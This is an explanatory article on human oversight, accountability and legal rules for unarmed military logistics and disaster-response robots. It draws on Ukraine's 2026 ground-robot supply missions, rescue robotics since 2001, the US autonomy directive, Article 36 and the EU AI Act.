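# Human oversight and accountability for autonomous logistics and disaster-response robots

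## What are these robots, and how much do they decide for themselves?

Logistics and disaster-response robots are machines that carry loads, collect casualties, search wreckage or fight fires with nobody aboard. Armies mostly use uncrewed ground vehicles, which are steered remotely by a person or driven by their own software. These take ammunition, food and water to soldiers in exposed positions and bring back the wounded. Emergency services use small robots that crawl into collapsed buildings, aircraft that survey damage, and boats and submersibles that inspect bridges and harbours. Most of this work involves no weapons, and it has received little attention in the public debate about military autonomy, which is mostly about weapons. But a supply vehicle can still run over a child, and a search robot can pass a trapped person without anyone noticing. Who should have prevented such harm, and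 who must answer for it, depends a good deal on which decisions a person made and which the software made.

### One supply run and one search

In October 2026, a robot from the Lava regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard, made a 20-kilometre supply run in the Kharkiv sector of the front. Software drove 93% of the route and a human operator steered the other 1.4 kilometres, according to *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi based on the regiment's account.

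Before the supply robot set out, another robotic vehicle scanned the route with lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, according to 24 Kanal's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026). The system used the measurements to build a three-dimensional model of the terrain, and the supply robot navigated by this model. Its cameras detected the road, the road's edges and any obstacles in real time, and the software chose how to manoeuvre around the obstacles. The operator could change the route and set a speed for each section. The operator also took over the steering before a patch of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), a summary of a radio interview with Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion.

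The model shows the ground as it was on the day of the scan, so the cameras have to detect anything that has appeared since, such as a crater or a burnt-out truck. Somebody also has to get a scanning vehicle down the road once before the software can drive on it.

On this run, the robot made the steering decisions, while people decided that the run should happen, which road to take and how fast to go on each part of it. Kopach describes the operator as becoming a dispatcher instead of a driver. Reports a month later, apparently of the same run, were less precise. Charter 97's *Бойцы «Хартии» первыми в мире применили наземного робота под управлением ИИ* (2026), relaying the regiment's video, said the robot covered almost 20 kilometres without the operator's involvement. The omission of 1.4 kilometres is important despite the short distance, because the unit did not leave the driving to the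 software on that stretch.

The search began a quarter of a century earlier, shortly after midnight on 12 September 2001, when rescue teams started sending robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center in New York. An operator steered each robot by watching the picture from its camera. The robots, which ranged from the size of a shoebox to that of a carry-on suitcase, reached places that people and dogs could not. They went two to three times farther in than a camera on a pole, the nearest comparable tool. They found no survivors, because there were none left to find. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* describes the search. It was written at the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a Texas research centre whose members worked at the site.

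That search was teleoperation, in which a person continuously steers the robot from a distance, seeing through its sensors. Most of the supply run was supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full autonomy, a person would still set the task, but the robot would complete it with nobody watching who could intervene.

These labels fit a task at a given moment better than they fit a machine. The Lava robot, for example, changed its level of autonomy when it reached the bushes. Drew (2021), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications*, a review of research on teams of rescue robots, describes this as sliding or adjustable autonomy, where a robot moves along a scale between full autonomy and teleoperation as circumstances change. The level can also change when nobody wants it to. A steered robot that loses its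 radio link may simply stop, but if its software drives on, the robot is fully autonomous until the link returns.

A low level of autonomy does not guarantee good oversight either. Remote steering requires long concentration, and 24 Kanal notes that a mistake can ruin the mission. Letting software steer may help people oversee everything else. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that it freed the crew to watch for mines and Russian drones.

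### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose that the supply robot, while driving itself, had struck a farmer crossing the road.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Here the duty would presumably fall on the battalion's commander, who would have to find out what the robot did and why, report it, and accept a reprimand or an order to change the practice. Because this duty can come with a position, a commander can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong.

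Moral responsibility is about whether anyone deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew and could have done. An operator who set a crawling speed near houses and kept watching the screen may deserve no blame, while one who set the top speed to get the job over with deserves a good deal.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It can exist without blame, as when a state pays the farmer's family for an accident nobody could have foreseen. Someone can also be to blame but not liable, as when a legal immunity stops the family's claim before a court hears it.

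The same distinctions apply to robots that search rubble. Before 2001, CRASAR's researchers had noticed that one person could not both drive a robot through debris and watch its camera feed properly, so operators could drive past a victim lying in front of the robot. If that happened in a real search, the leader of the search team would have to account for it. The operator might deserve little blame, and whoever assigned one person to a two-person job might deserve more. Whether the victim's family could claim compensation would depend on the country's laws on rescue services.

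More autonomy tends to increase the number of people to question after an accident. With a teleoperated vehicle, the obvious person to start with is the operator. For the Lava run, InternetUA names the German company Apex.AI and the Ukrainian-Estonian firm Farsight Vision as suppliers of the technology. The regiment's specialists helped write the technical requirements and run the field tests. The run also depended on whoever made the scan, set the speeds and watched the vehicle. An accident on the self-driven stretch could have resulted from an error by any of these people, or from a combination of errors that would not have caused it individually.

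### Ukraine's ground robots in 2026

No other armed force has published figures for supply robots on a scale close to Ukraine's, and drones pushed the country into using them. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach the front. Large trucks bring a load to a distribution point in the rear, pickups carry it on, then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and soldiers take it the last part on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Ground robots took over the final stretch, from the last place a crewed vehicle can reach at tolerable risk to the position that needs the supplies.

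The wounded cross the same ground in the other direction. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle and sent a robot called Bizon. It travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. A first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies by onboard camera, hit the robot on the way, and the robot lost communications for a time, but the soldier survived. In another case that Bidochko recounts, a soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots sent to fetch him never got him out, and the seventh brought him back alive after a mission of 64 kilometres. (Whether the law protects such a vehicle from attack is a question of its own.)

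Monthly totals for January to August come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). October's total comes from *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. November's comes from *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which also gives a total of 203,019 for the first eleven months. September's figure is that total minus the other ten months.

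| Month, 2026 | Logistics and evacuation missions | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +449 |
| March | 9,072 | +1,112 |
| April | 11,028 | +1,956 |
| May | 14,059 | +3,031 |
| June | 16,664 | +2,605 |
| July | 19,940 | +3,276 |
| August | 25,143 | +5,203 |
| September | about 28,500 | about +3,300 |
| October | 31,398 | about +2,900 |
| November | 31,769 | +371 |

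The November count averages more than a thousand missions a day. It is barely higher than October's, after seven months in which the monthly total rose by about two thousand or more each time. Mud, losses or a shortage of machines could explain one flat month, and it is too early to conclude that the count has reached its limit.

The counts come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' digital combat system. *DELTA expands* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, describes how the result is checked after a unit completes a mission, and how the system then writes a report and calculates "e-points", credits based on set criteria. Units therefore have a reason to report every success, and the check gives some protection against invented ones. They have no comparable reason to report a robot that burned halfway through a mission. The totals are a fair measure of work done,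 but they don't show how often the work fails.

They also combine supply and evacuation. In two weeks of December 2025, when the scheme was new, DELTA registered 4,300 verified logistics missions and about 60 evacuations, or roughly one evacuation for every seventy supply runs. DELTA had only just started recording evacuations, so the true proportion may have been higher, but most missions clearly carried cargo.

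Estimates of how much ground-robot work is supply and evacuation vary widely. Bidochko says that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an officer of the ground forces, who put the logistics and evacuation share for Ukrainian ground robots generally at 47%. The gap is a good reason not to apply the brigade's figure to the whole army, but it isn't evidence of a trend, because the first figure describes one well-equipped brigade and the second describes the whole country a year or so earlier.

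People often confuse that share with the portion of a unit's supplies that travels by robot. *Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, puts that portion at 80% for the same brigade and 90% for the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Each of the brigade's robots can deliver up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) per mission. Bidochko writes that the brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. The brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

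The Unex, an electric amphibious model, can carry much more, up to 1,700 kilograms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine carries out first logistics mission using an amphibious UGV*. The article also describes a trip of more than 40 kilometres in which an amphibious robot of the 93rd Mechanized Brigade carried ammunition and food. It drove on wheels over land and swam across rivers and canals, so it needed no bridges. Buyers can also fit the Unex for evacuation or mine clearance, or with a weapon station. One unit can therefore use the model for deliveries and another can use it for combat, which complicates any rule that sorts machines by type.

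Losses are heavy, but the figures are rough. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a Ukrainian officer says that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. According to InternetUA's summary of the Kopach interview, a robot usually lasts three or four missions in active sectors. That cannot be true of the whole front. If every robot lasted four missions, November's missions alone would have used up nearly 8,000 robots. The government planned to buy 25,000 by the end of June, according to C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026), which over half a year is little more than 4,000 a month. Most missions probably take place in quieter areas or end with a robot that can go out again.

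### Who is driving

People steer nearly all of these vehicles. The evidence for this is consistent but indirect, because the ministry does not publish separate figures for steered and self-driven missions.

A supply run driven mostly by software was still news in the autumn of 2026. Besides the Lava run, Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, attributes a 17-hour run to Achilles brigade robots with a driving kit from the manufacturer Tencore. Tencore calls the operation a world first. It had earlier said that a summer combat mission, by a unit it did not name, was only "maybe" the world's first. Two units and the manufacturer all claim firsts, so it is hard to say who was ahead. A handful of such runs is a very small fraction of the more than 30,000 missions carried out each month.

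According to Kopach, rough ground and barriers currently limit the software to an average of 20 to 30% of typical routes. His 93% came on a road that suited the system and that another vehicle had scanned, so it does not represent the technology's normal performance.

Units also put effort into keeping robots linked to their operators. The Lowy Institute's article describes crews who combine Starlink satellite connections with backup radios and airborne relays, and who still need workarounds for jamming. An army would need fewer of these measures if its robots drove themselves, and reducing dependence on the link is one of the main reasons for the Lava experiment.

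Human drivers bring their own habits to these robots. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* quotes a specialist named Kushniarou, who describes operators using one supply route for half a year, which made it easy for Russian drones to wait along it. An executive at a robot manufacturer adds that ground-robot drivers, unlike drone pilots, have no simulators to train on. Training is expanding, though. Ukraine opened its first school for ground-robot operators in late 2024, and by mid-2026 seven private schools held defence ministry certificates, according to the journal War on the Rocks. Many new drivers have also started in a short time, as the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026.

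The robots have also changed who makes some decisions. Ukrainian officers whom Bidochko cites say that ground robots let junior officers choose how to carry out a commander's intent, and that the live picture lets a battle captain coordinate units directly, without waiting for approvals to pass through the hierarchy. This change is unrelated to software autonomy, but it matters for accountability because the person who sends a robot down a particular road may now be quite junior.

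The regiment plans to use the self-driving system for evacuation. It also hopes that one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles, though human attention limits how many. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced the aim of having ground robots do all front-line logistics.

### Other armies and aid convoys

Russia, facing the same drones, has moved much less of its supply to ground robots. They carry about 0.2% of Russian logistics volume, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. Most of the vehicles lack armour and battery range is short, but their control channels are good. Russian military documents found for the report list stable Starlink links among the strengths.

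NATO members are mainly still learning from Ukraine, whose ground robots carry out more than 150 missions in an average morning. At the exercise Crystal Arrow in Latvia in May 2026, one side had ground robots and the other had only aerial drones. Andris Brūveris, the Latvian battalion commander whose side used the robots, had relied on Ukrainian veterans for training and tactics. He told C4ISRNET that the machines were "here to stay" and that his own forces were a little behind. The best-known Western vehicle in this class is the THeMIS, a tracked carrier from the Estonian firm Milrem Robotics. Shephard Media's *NATO’s Crystal Arrow factors in Ukrainian UGV lessons as European interest grows* forecasts that more than 150 of them will be in service before the end of the year.

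The United States began earlier and for a different reason, to reduce the weight that infantry soldiers carry. In 2019 the US Army ordered several hundred small eight-wheeled carriers from General Dynamics to haul equipment for foot patrols. It has also experimented with convoys in which uncrewed trucks follow a lead truck driven by soldiers, so a human chooses the route and the software only has to follow. War on the Rocks warns that an army fighting far from home would find Ukraine's approach harder to copy, because spare parts, repair teams and communications would have to travel with the fleet.

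Aid agencies face a problem similar to Ukraine's, though they are not party to the war. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, uses amphibious trucks with huge tyres, made by Sherp, to reach places such as flooded parts of South Sudan. Their drivers risk both dangerous terrain and armed attack. With the German Aerospace Center, the agency has worked on equipping these trucks for teleoperation, so that a driver in a control room can steer by camera and satellite link, with some assistance from software. This is meant to keep the driver out of danger. The same people still make the other decisions in an aid delivery, such as whether a road is safe enough to try and who receives the food.

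### Robots at disasters since 2001

Civilian rescuers have used robots for much longer than Ukrainian forces at the front have, but far less often. At the World Trade Center, robots helped with the search until 21 September 2001. From 23 September they inspected the underground wall that held back the surrounding soil, until the last robot on site wore out on 2 October. By 2016 CRASAR had counted another 49 disasters, in 17 countries, in which responders used some kind of robot. Responders used ground robots in 24 of them, including mine accidents, the search of the cathedral in Christchurch after the 2011 earthquake, and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Drew counted differently, working from published field reports, and found at least 40 cases between 2001 and early 2021. Either count averages two to four deployments a year worldwide, while Ukrainian units now run about forty missions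 an hour.

The number is low partly because robots are useful only at some disaster sites. After several earthquakes, CRASAR advised that small ground robots are worth sending into large collapsed buildings, where survivors may lie deeper than the six metres or so that a camera on a wand can reach. In a wooden family house, a dog team finds people quickly and a robot adds nothing. Heavy robots like those used for bomb disposal do not fit the gaps in rubble, and they may set off a second collapse if they push debris aside. High prices and poor reliability were also obstacles for years. Early land and marine robots cost between $35,000 and $400,000 and often ran for less than 20 hours between failures.

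Because of that unreliability, CRASAR used to send its own experts with its robots. By January 2016 it could give the Greek coast guard on Lesbos a remote-controlled lifeguard buoy called EMILY, train the crew in a few days and leave them to operate it themselves. The centre welcomed this partly because it ended the "liability of embedding an outsider" in a rescue team. A rescue service that runs its own robot is also easier to hold to account than one that relies on a borrowed robot and an outside expert.

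According to CRASAR, researchers before 2001 expected that rescuers would soon be able to give a robot a task and have it do the work alone and return. They saw teleoperation, or steering by remote control, as a stopgap until the software was ready. At the World Trade Center and in later disasters, they found that responders preferred teleoperation for almost every task, including with aircraft and boats. Time is short and every disaster holds surprises, so rescuers want to see what the robot sees in real time and change the plan immediately when something unexpected appears. A robot that reports back only when it finishes could spend an hour searching the wrong place before anyone can redirect it.

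A robot sent into rubble is there largely to let a person look inside. Structural specialists use the view to work out how to lift debris without crushing whoever lies beneath it, and doctors can talk to a trapped person through the robot's speaker and microphone during an extraction that may take four to ten hours. Even if the robot could navigate perfectly by itself, these jobs would still need someone watching, and that person would still want to tell it where to go. This is a stronger reason for human control than technical immaturity, because better software would not remove it.

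Technical limits also restrict autonomy. Drew lists smoke, moving obstacles and collapsed metal structures that interfere with radio, and concludes that motion planning is mature in warehouses but remains a great challenge in disaster areas. Only four of his 40 cases involved three or more robots at once. The robots had some autonomy in two of these, both with marine robots, and did not explicitly cooperate in any of the four. He expected people to remain in the control loop for the foreseeable future because an error, such as failing to recognise a victim, can be so serious. His review dates from March 2021 and software has improved enormously since, so his judgement of what is technically possible is more likely to be out of date than his record of what had happened.

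Civilian autonomy has gone furthest in wildfire response, for the opposite reasons to those that hold it back in rubble. The air above a fire is mostly open, the target is hot and bright, and whether it stays small depends on minutes. In 2024 the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the Californian company Rain demonstrated a Black Hawk helicopter that, on commands from a tablet, took off, located a small test fire and dropped water on it. This was supervised autonomy, because the person with the tablet gave the mission and could watch it. The level of autonomy was higher than the Lava robot's because the software both flew the aircraft and worked out where the water should go.

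XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition that the American XPRIZE foundation opened in 2023, requires more autonomy. In its autonomous response track, a team's system has to find a dangerous fire somewhere in an area of 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within ten minutes, while leaving decoy fires alone. The Lava robot's software chose a path around obstacles on a road that people had picked, whereas a system that meets the XPRIZE rules has to judge whether a fire is a threat or just a farmer burning brush. The ten-minute limit also gives a supervisor little time to disagree with that judgement.

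## Which rules cover a robot that carries no weapon?

No treaty deals specifically with unarmed robots, whether they work in a war or after an earthquake. The rules that apply to them come from general policies on military AI and from civilian law on software, machinery and aircraft. A European fire brigade that bought a self-driving carrier would have to follow several binding rules about its software, while an army using the same carrier at the front has few.

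### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The best-known national policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the US armed forces. Section 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the first version in 2012, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that a surveillance drone without weapons falls outside the policy. The directive would therefore not apply to an American equivalent of the Lava robot, even if it drove itself all the way from depot to trench.

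Autonomy also has a narrower meaning in the directive than it has for a supply run. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on who steers, so a vehicle that drives itself for 40 kilometres is still semi-autonomous if it fires only at targets an operator has selected.

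Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

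In the first review, these officials check the design and the plans. The design must let the people in charge of the weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area they intended, it must stop or ask for further input. The plans must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. In the second review, they look for demonstrated results. Operators must be able to understand the controls, engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, and someone must be monitoring its surroundings for changes that could make it fail.

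According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, the phrase about human judgement requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, and nobody has to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

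An unarmed robot goes through neither review. It only has to pass the procurement and safety tests that the army applies to its other vehicles.

There is a reasonable case for leaving an unarmed carrier out of the directive. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and a carrier that runs over a child has not engaged anyone in that sense. The Pentagon's most senior officials also can't examine every self-driving cargo vehicle. But several of their checks have little to do with shooting. Monitoring for changes in the surroundings would be just as useful for a vehicle whose map predates last night's shelling, and so would training operators on where the software tends to fail. The Lava operator took over before the dense vegetation, presumably because the crew knew the software's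 limits. An American crew would need the same knowledge, but the directive does not require anyone to provide it.

### What changes when someone adds a gun

If a US unit mounted a machine gun on a supply vehicle, the directive would immediately apply to that vehicle. The level of scrutiny would depend on how the gun's targets are selected.

| Vehicle | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
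|---|---|---|
| Unarmed carrier, steered or self-driving | No | No |
| Carrier whose gun fires only at targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Carrier whose gun, under an operator's supervision, selects and shoots only equipment, such as drones, to defend uncrewed vehicles | Yes | No |
| Carrier whose gun selects and shoots people by itself | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |

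Even without senior approval, an armed version needs realistic testing, trained operators, understandable controls and a legal review of the modification.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles could become important for supply work, because drones destroy so many of the robots. Scharre notes that the Pentagon added it in 2023, and that such weapons previously needed senior approval. He also points out that, oddly, the exemption limits supervised weapons on vehicles with people aboard to local defence against attacks that are urgent or that come in overwhelming numbers, but sets no such limit for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. On paper, the rules therefore restrict an automatic gun less on a robot that carries water than on a truck that carries soldiers. The exemption covers only guns that aim at equipment, but rounds fired at a low-flying drone can still hit a person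 behind it.

Armies also modify vehicles after delivery, often in workshops near the front. The directive makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region, responsible for ensuring that no modification takes a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

A software setting may determine whether a weapon needs senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission themselves, although the operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids review, only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. That leaves room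 for argument about an autonomous mode that the manufacturer has built but the army promises not to use.

A robot that carries no weapon may still be connected to one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A supply robot's cameras film everything along its route. If targeting software used that footage, the robot would arguably be part of a weapon system, even if it carried only rations. The 2023 text does not clearly settle whether the robot would still count as an unarmed platform.

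### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards.

In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, appeared in the week the deadline expired. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new command that will bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes, and does not mention a revised directive. This omission is only weak evidence that there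 is no revision, and the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. On the public record, the 2023 text still stands, including its exclusion of unarmed platforms. The president's order does not require the Pentagon to remove that exclusion.

Critics have mostly worried that the revision would loosen the rules for weapons. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to measure any change because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has revealed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons.

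Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill would codify the review process and require that people can supervise and interrupt a system, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could help with supply robots, since Ukraine's mission totals leave out failures. But the provisions deal with autonomous weapons and military AI, so the bill's final definitions will determine whether a near miss by an unarmed carrier has to be recorded. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for some of the checking, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

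### Policies for all military AI

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, covering both combat and non-combat uses. Under these principles, staff remain responsible for how they develop and use AI, and must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The people who work with a system must understand it well enough to audit it. Each system must have well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life, and someone must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways after deployment. For a supply robot, this would mean testing the navigation software on the kinds of road it will use and providing a working stop command.

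The principles are less secure in 2026 than they were. The 2023 directive incorporates them into weapons policy, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The White House memorandum of June neither repeats the five principles nor repeals them by name, but it orders national security agencies to bring their policies into line with its own requirements. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that it also rescinds the memorandum on AI that President Biden signed in October 2024.

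For an unarmed robot, the June memorandum may now be the more useful text, because one clause covers all the AI that these agencies adopt. Such systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A self-driving carrier that nobody could stop would fail that test. But the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a farmer injured by the carrier could not sue under it.

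Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, whether or not the system carries a weapon, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO's AI principles, which date from October 2021, resemble the five American principles but add an explicit commitment to lawfulness. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

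The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording of rules on human involvement. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO requires appropriate judgement and care together with clear human responsibility. The US directive requires judgement over the use of force, so it requires nothing for a robot that never fires. British oversight and NATO responsibility apply to the AI itself. A British officer who sent out a self-driving carrier would need to know who was overseeing it and how, even if it carried only rations.

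The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers military AI generally, from weapons to office software. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. Endorsing states agree to test their systems, keep the ability to deactivate them, and train staff against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Senior officials are supposed to oversee "high-consequence" applications, which need not be weapons.

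The Declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides for itself which applications have high consequences. A robot that delivers water on an empty road might not qualify, but one that carries a wounded soldier through a minefield or drives itself through a village should.

### Is a supply robot a "means of warfare"?

These policies bind armies only as far as their own governments choose. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, adds a treaty obligation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Russia and nearly all NATO members are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but its own directives require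 legal reviews of weapons.

An unarmed carrier robot is not a weapon, but whether it is a "means of warfare" is open to dispute because the Protocol does not define that term.

Some lawyers read Article 36 broadly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, takes "methods and means" to include weapons in the widest sense and the way armies use them. The British military lawyer Justin McClelland argued in 2003, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, that the duty extends to equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A robot that supplies a mortar crew with shells fits that description fairly well. The article's purpose, which is to have states discover legal problems before a new technology reaches the battlefield, also supports the broad reading. Software that steers a heavy vehicle among civilians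 could cause such problems.

Others read it narrowly. The *HPCR Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which a group of experts produced through a Harvard programme, defines means of warfare as "weapons, weapon systems or platforms employed for the purposes of attack". A carrier that only delivers water falls outside that definition because it is not used to attack. The broad reading also has no obvious limit, since boots and field kitchens improve a force's ability to fight, yet no one thinks they need legal review. It is also not clear what a reviewer would look for, because few rules prohibit a method of carrying supplies.

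The narrow reading probably fits the treaty's words better, at least for a robot that carries food or water. The case is closer for one that carries ammunition. But a state can ask a lawyer to review the robot without settling this point first. A sensible review would cover whether the robot can detect people lying on the road, what it does when it loses its link near houses, and whether it could recognise an ambulance. These questions concern the duty to spare civilians in all military operations, which applies whether or not Article 36 does.

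The carrier becomes a weapon on either reading if soldiers mount a gun on it, or fill it with explosives and drive it into a bunker. A careful army would review such armed versions before units start improvising them. Article 36 reviews are a weak check on all these machines, though, because each state conducts its own, no outside body checks the result, and the state does not have to publish it.

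The current UN negotiations will not settle which rules apply to supply robots, because they cover only weapons. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

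Supply robots could more easily come up in a separate UN discussion of military AI in general, which had its own meetings in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged states to use those meetings to clarify how existing law applies and where they need new law. The organisation is concerned that protection of civilians will gradually weaken as armies accept less human judgement. That could happen with driving systems as well as targeting systems, but the legal debate still concentrates on targeting. For example, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the framework for military AI "contested and incomplete" and examines it mainly through lethal weapons.

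### When the robot goes to a flood instead

The US weapons directive gives no guidance for civilian emergencies either. It binds only the Defense Department, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in law enforcement or other settings outside armed conflict. The most detailed civilian rules for unarmed rescue robots are European.

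The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a military system comes within the law if someone uses it for civilian or humanitarian work, even temporarily. An army that lent its self-driving carriers to a flooded town could therefore bring them under the Act during the loan.

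The Act's heaviest duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. For emergencies, its Annex III lists software that evaluates emergency calls, software that dispatches police, firefighters or medical help or sets priorities for dispatching them, and systems for the triage of emergency patients, meaning the sorting of casualties by urgency when responders can't treat everyone at once. Whether software is on the list depends on what it decides, whatever kind of machine it runs on. A program that decides which of two collapsed buildings gets the only search team first is therefore very likely high-risk, while one that only steers a robot through the rubble is not on this list.

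Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to neglect. A dispatcher who may override the software but must justify it to a manager every time will probably not do so often.

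Developers normally have to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before anyone uses it. Article 46 makes an exception for sudden emergencies. If there is an imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities can start using a system before this has been shown, provided they request authorisation during the use or soon afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results, though the rescue may already be over by then.

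None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028. A rescue service that buys dispatch software this winter can legally use it for about a year before Article 14 takes effect, although a prudent buyer would write its requirements into the contract.

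### Machinery law

The physical risks of a ground robot, such as crushing someone, fall mainly under machinery law. In late 2026 the EU still applies its 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Both exclude machines specially designed for military or police purposes, but this exclusion does not cover firefighting robots. According to the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, that is true even in countries where some firefighters belong to the army.

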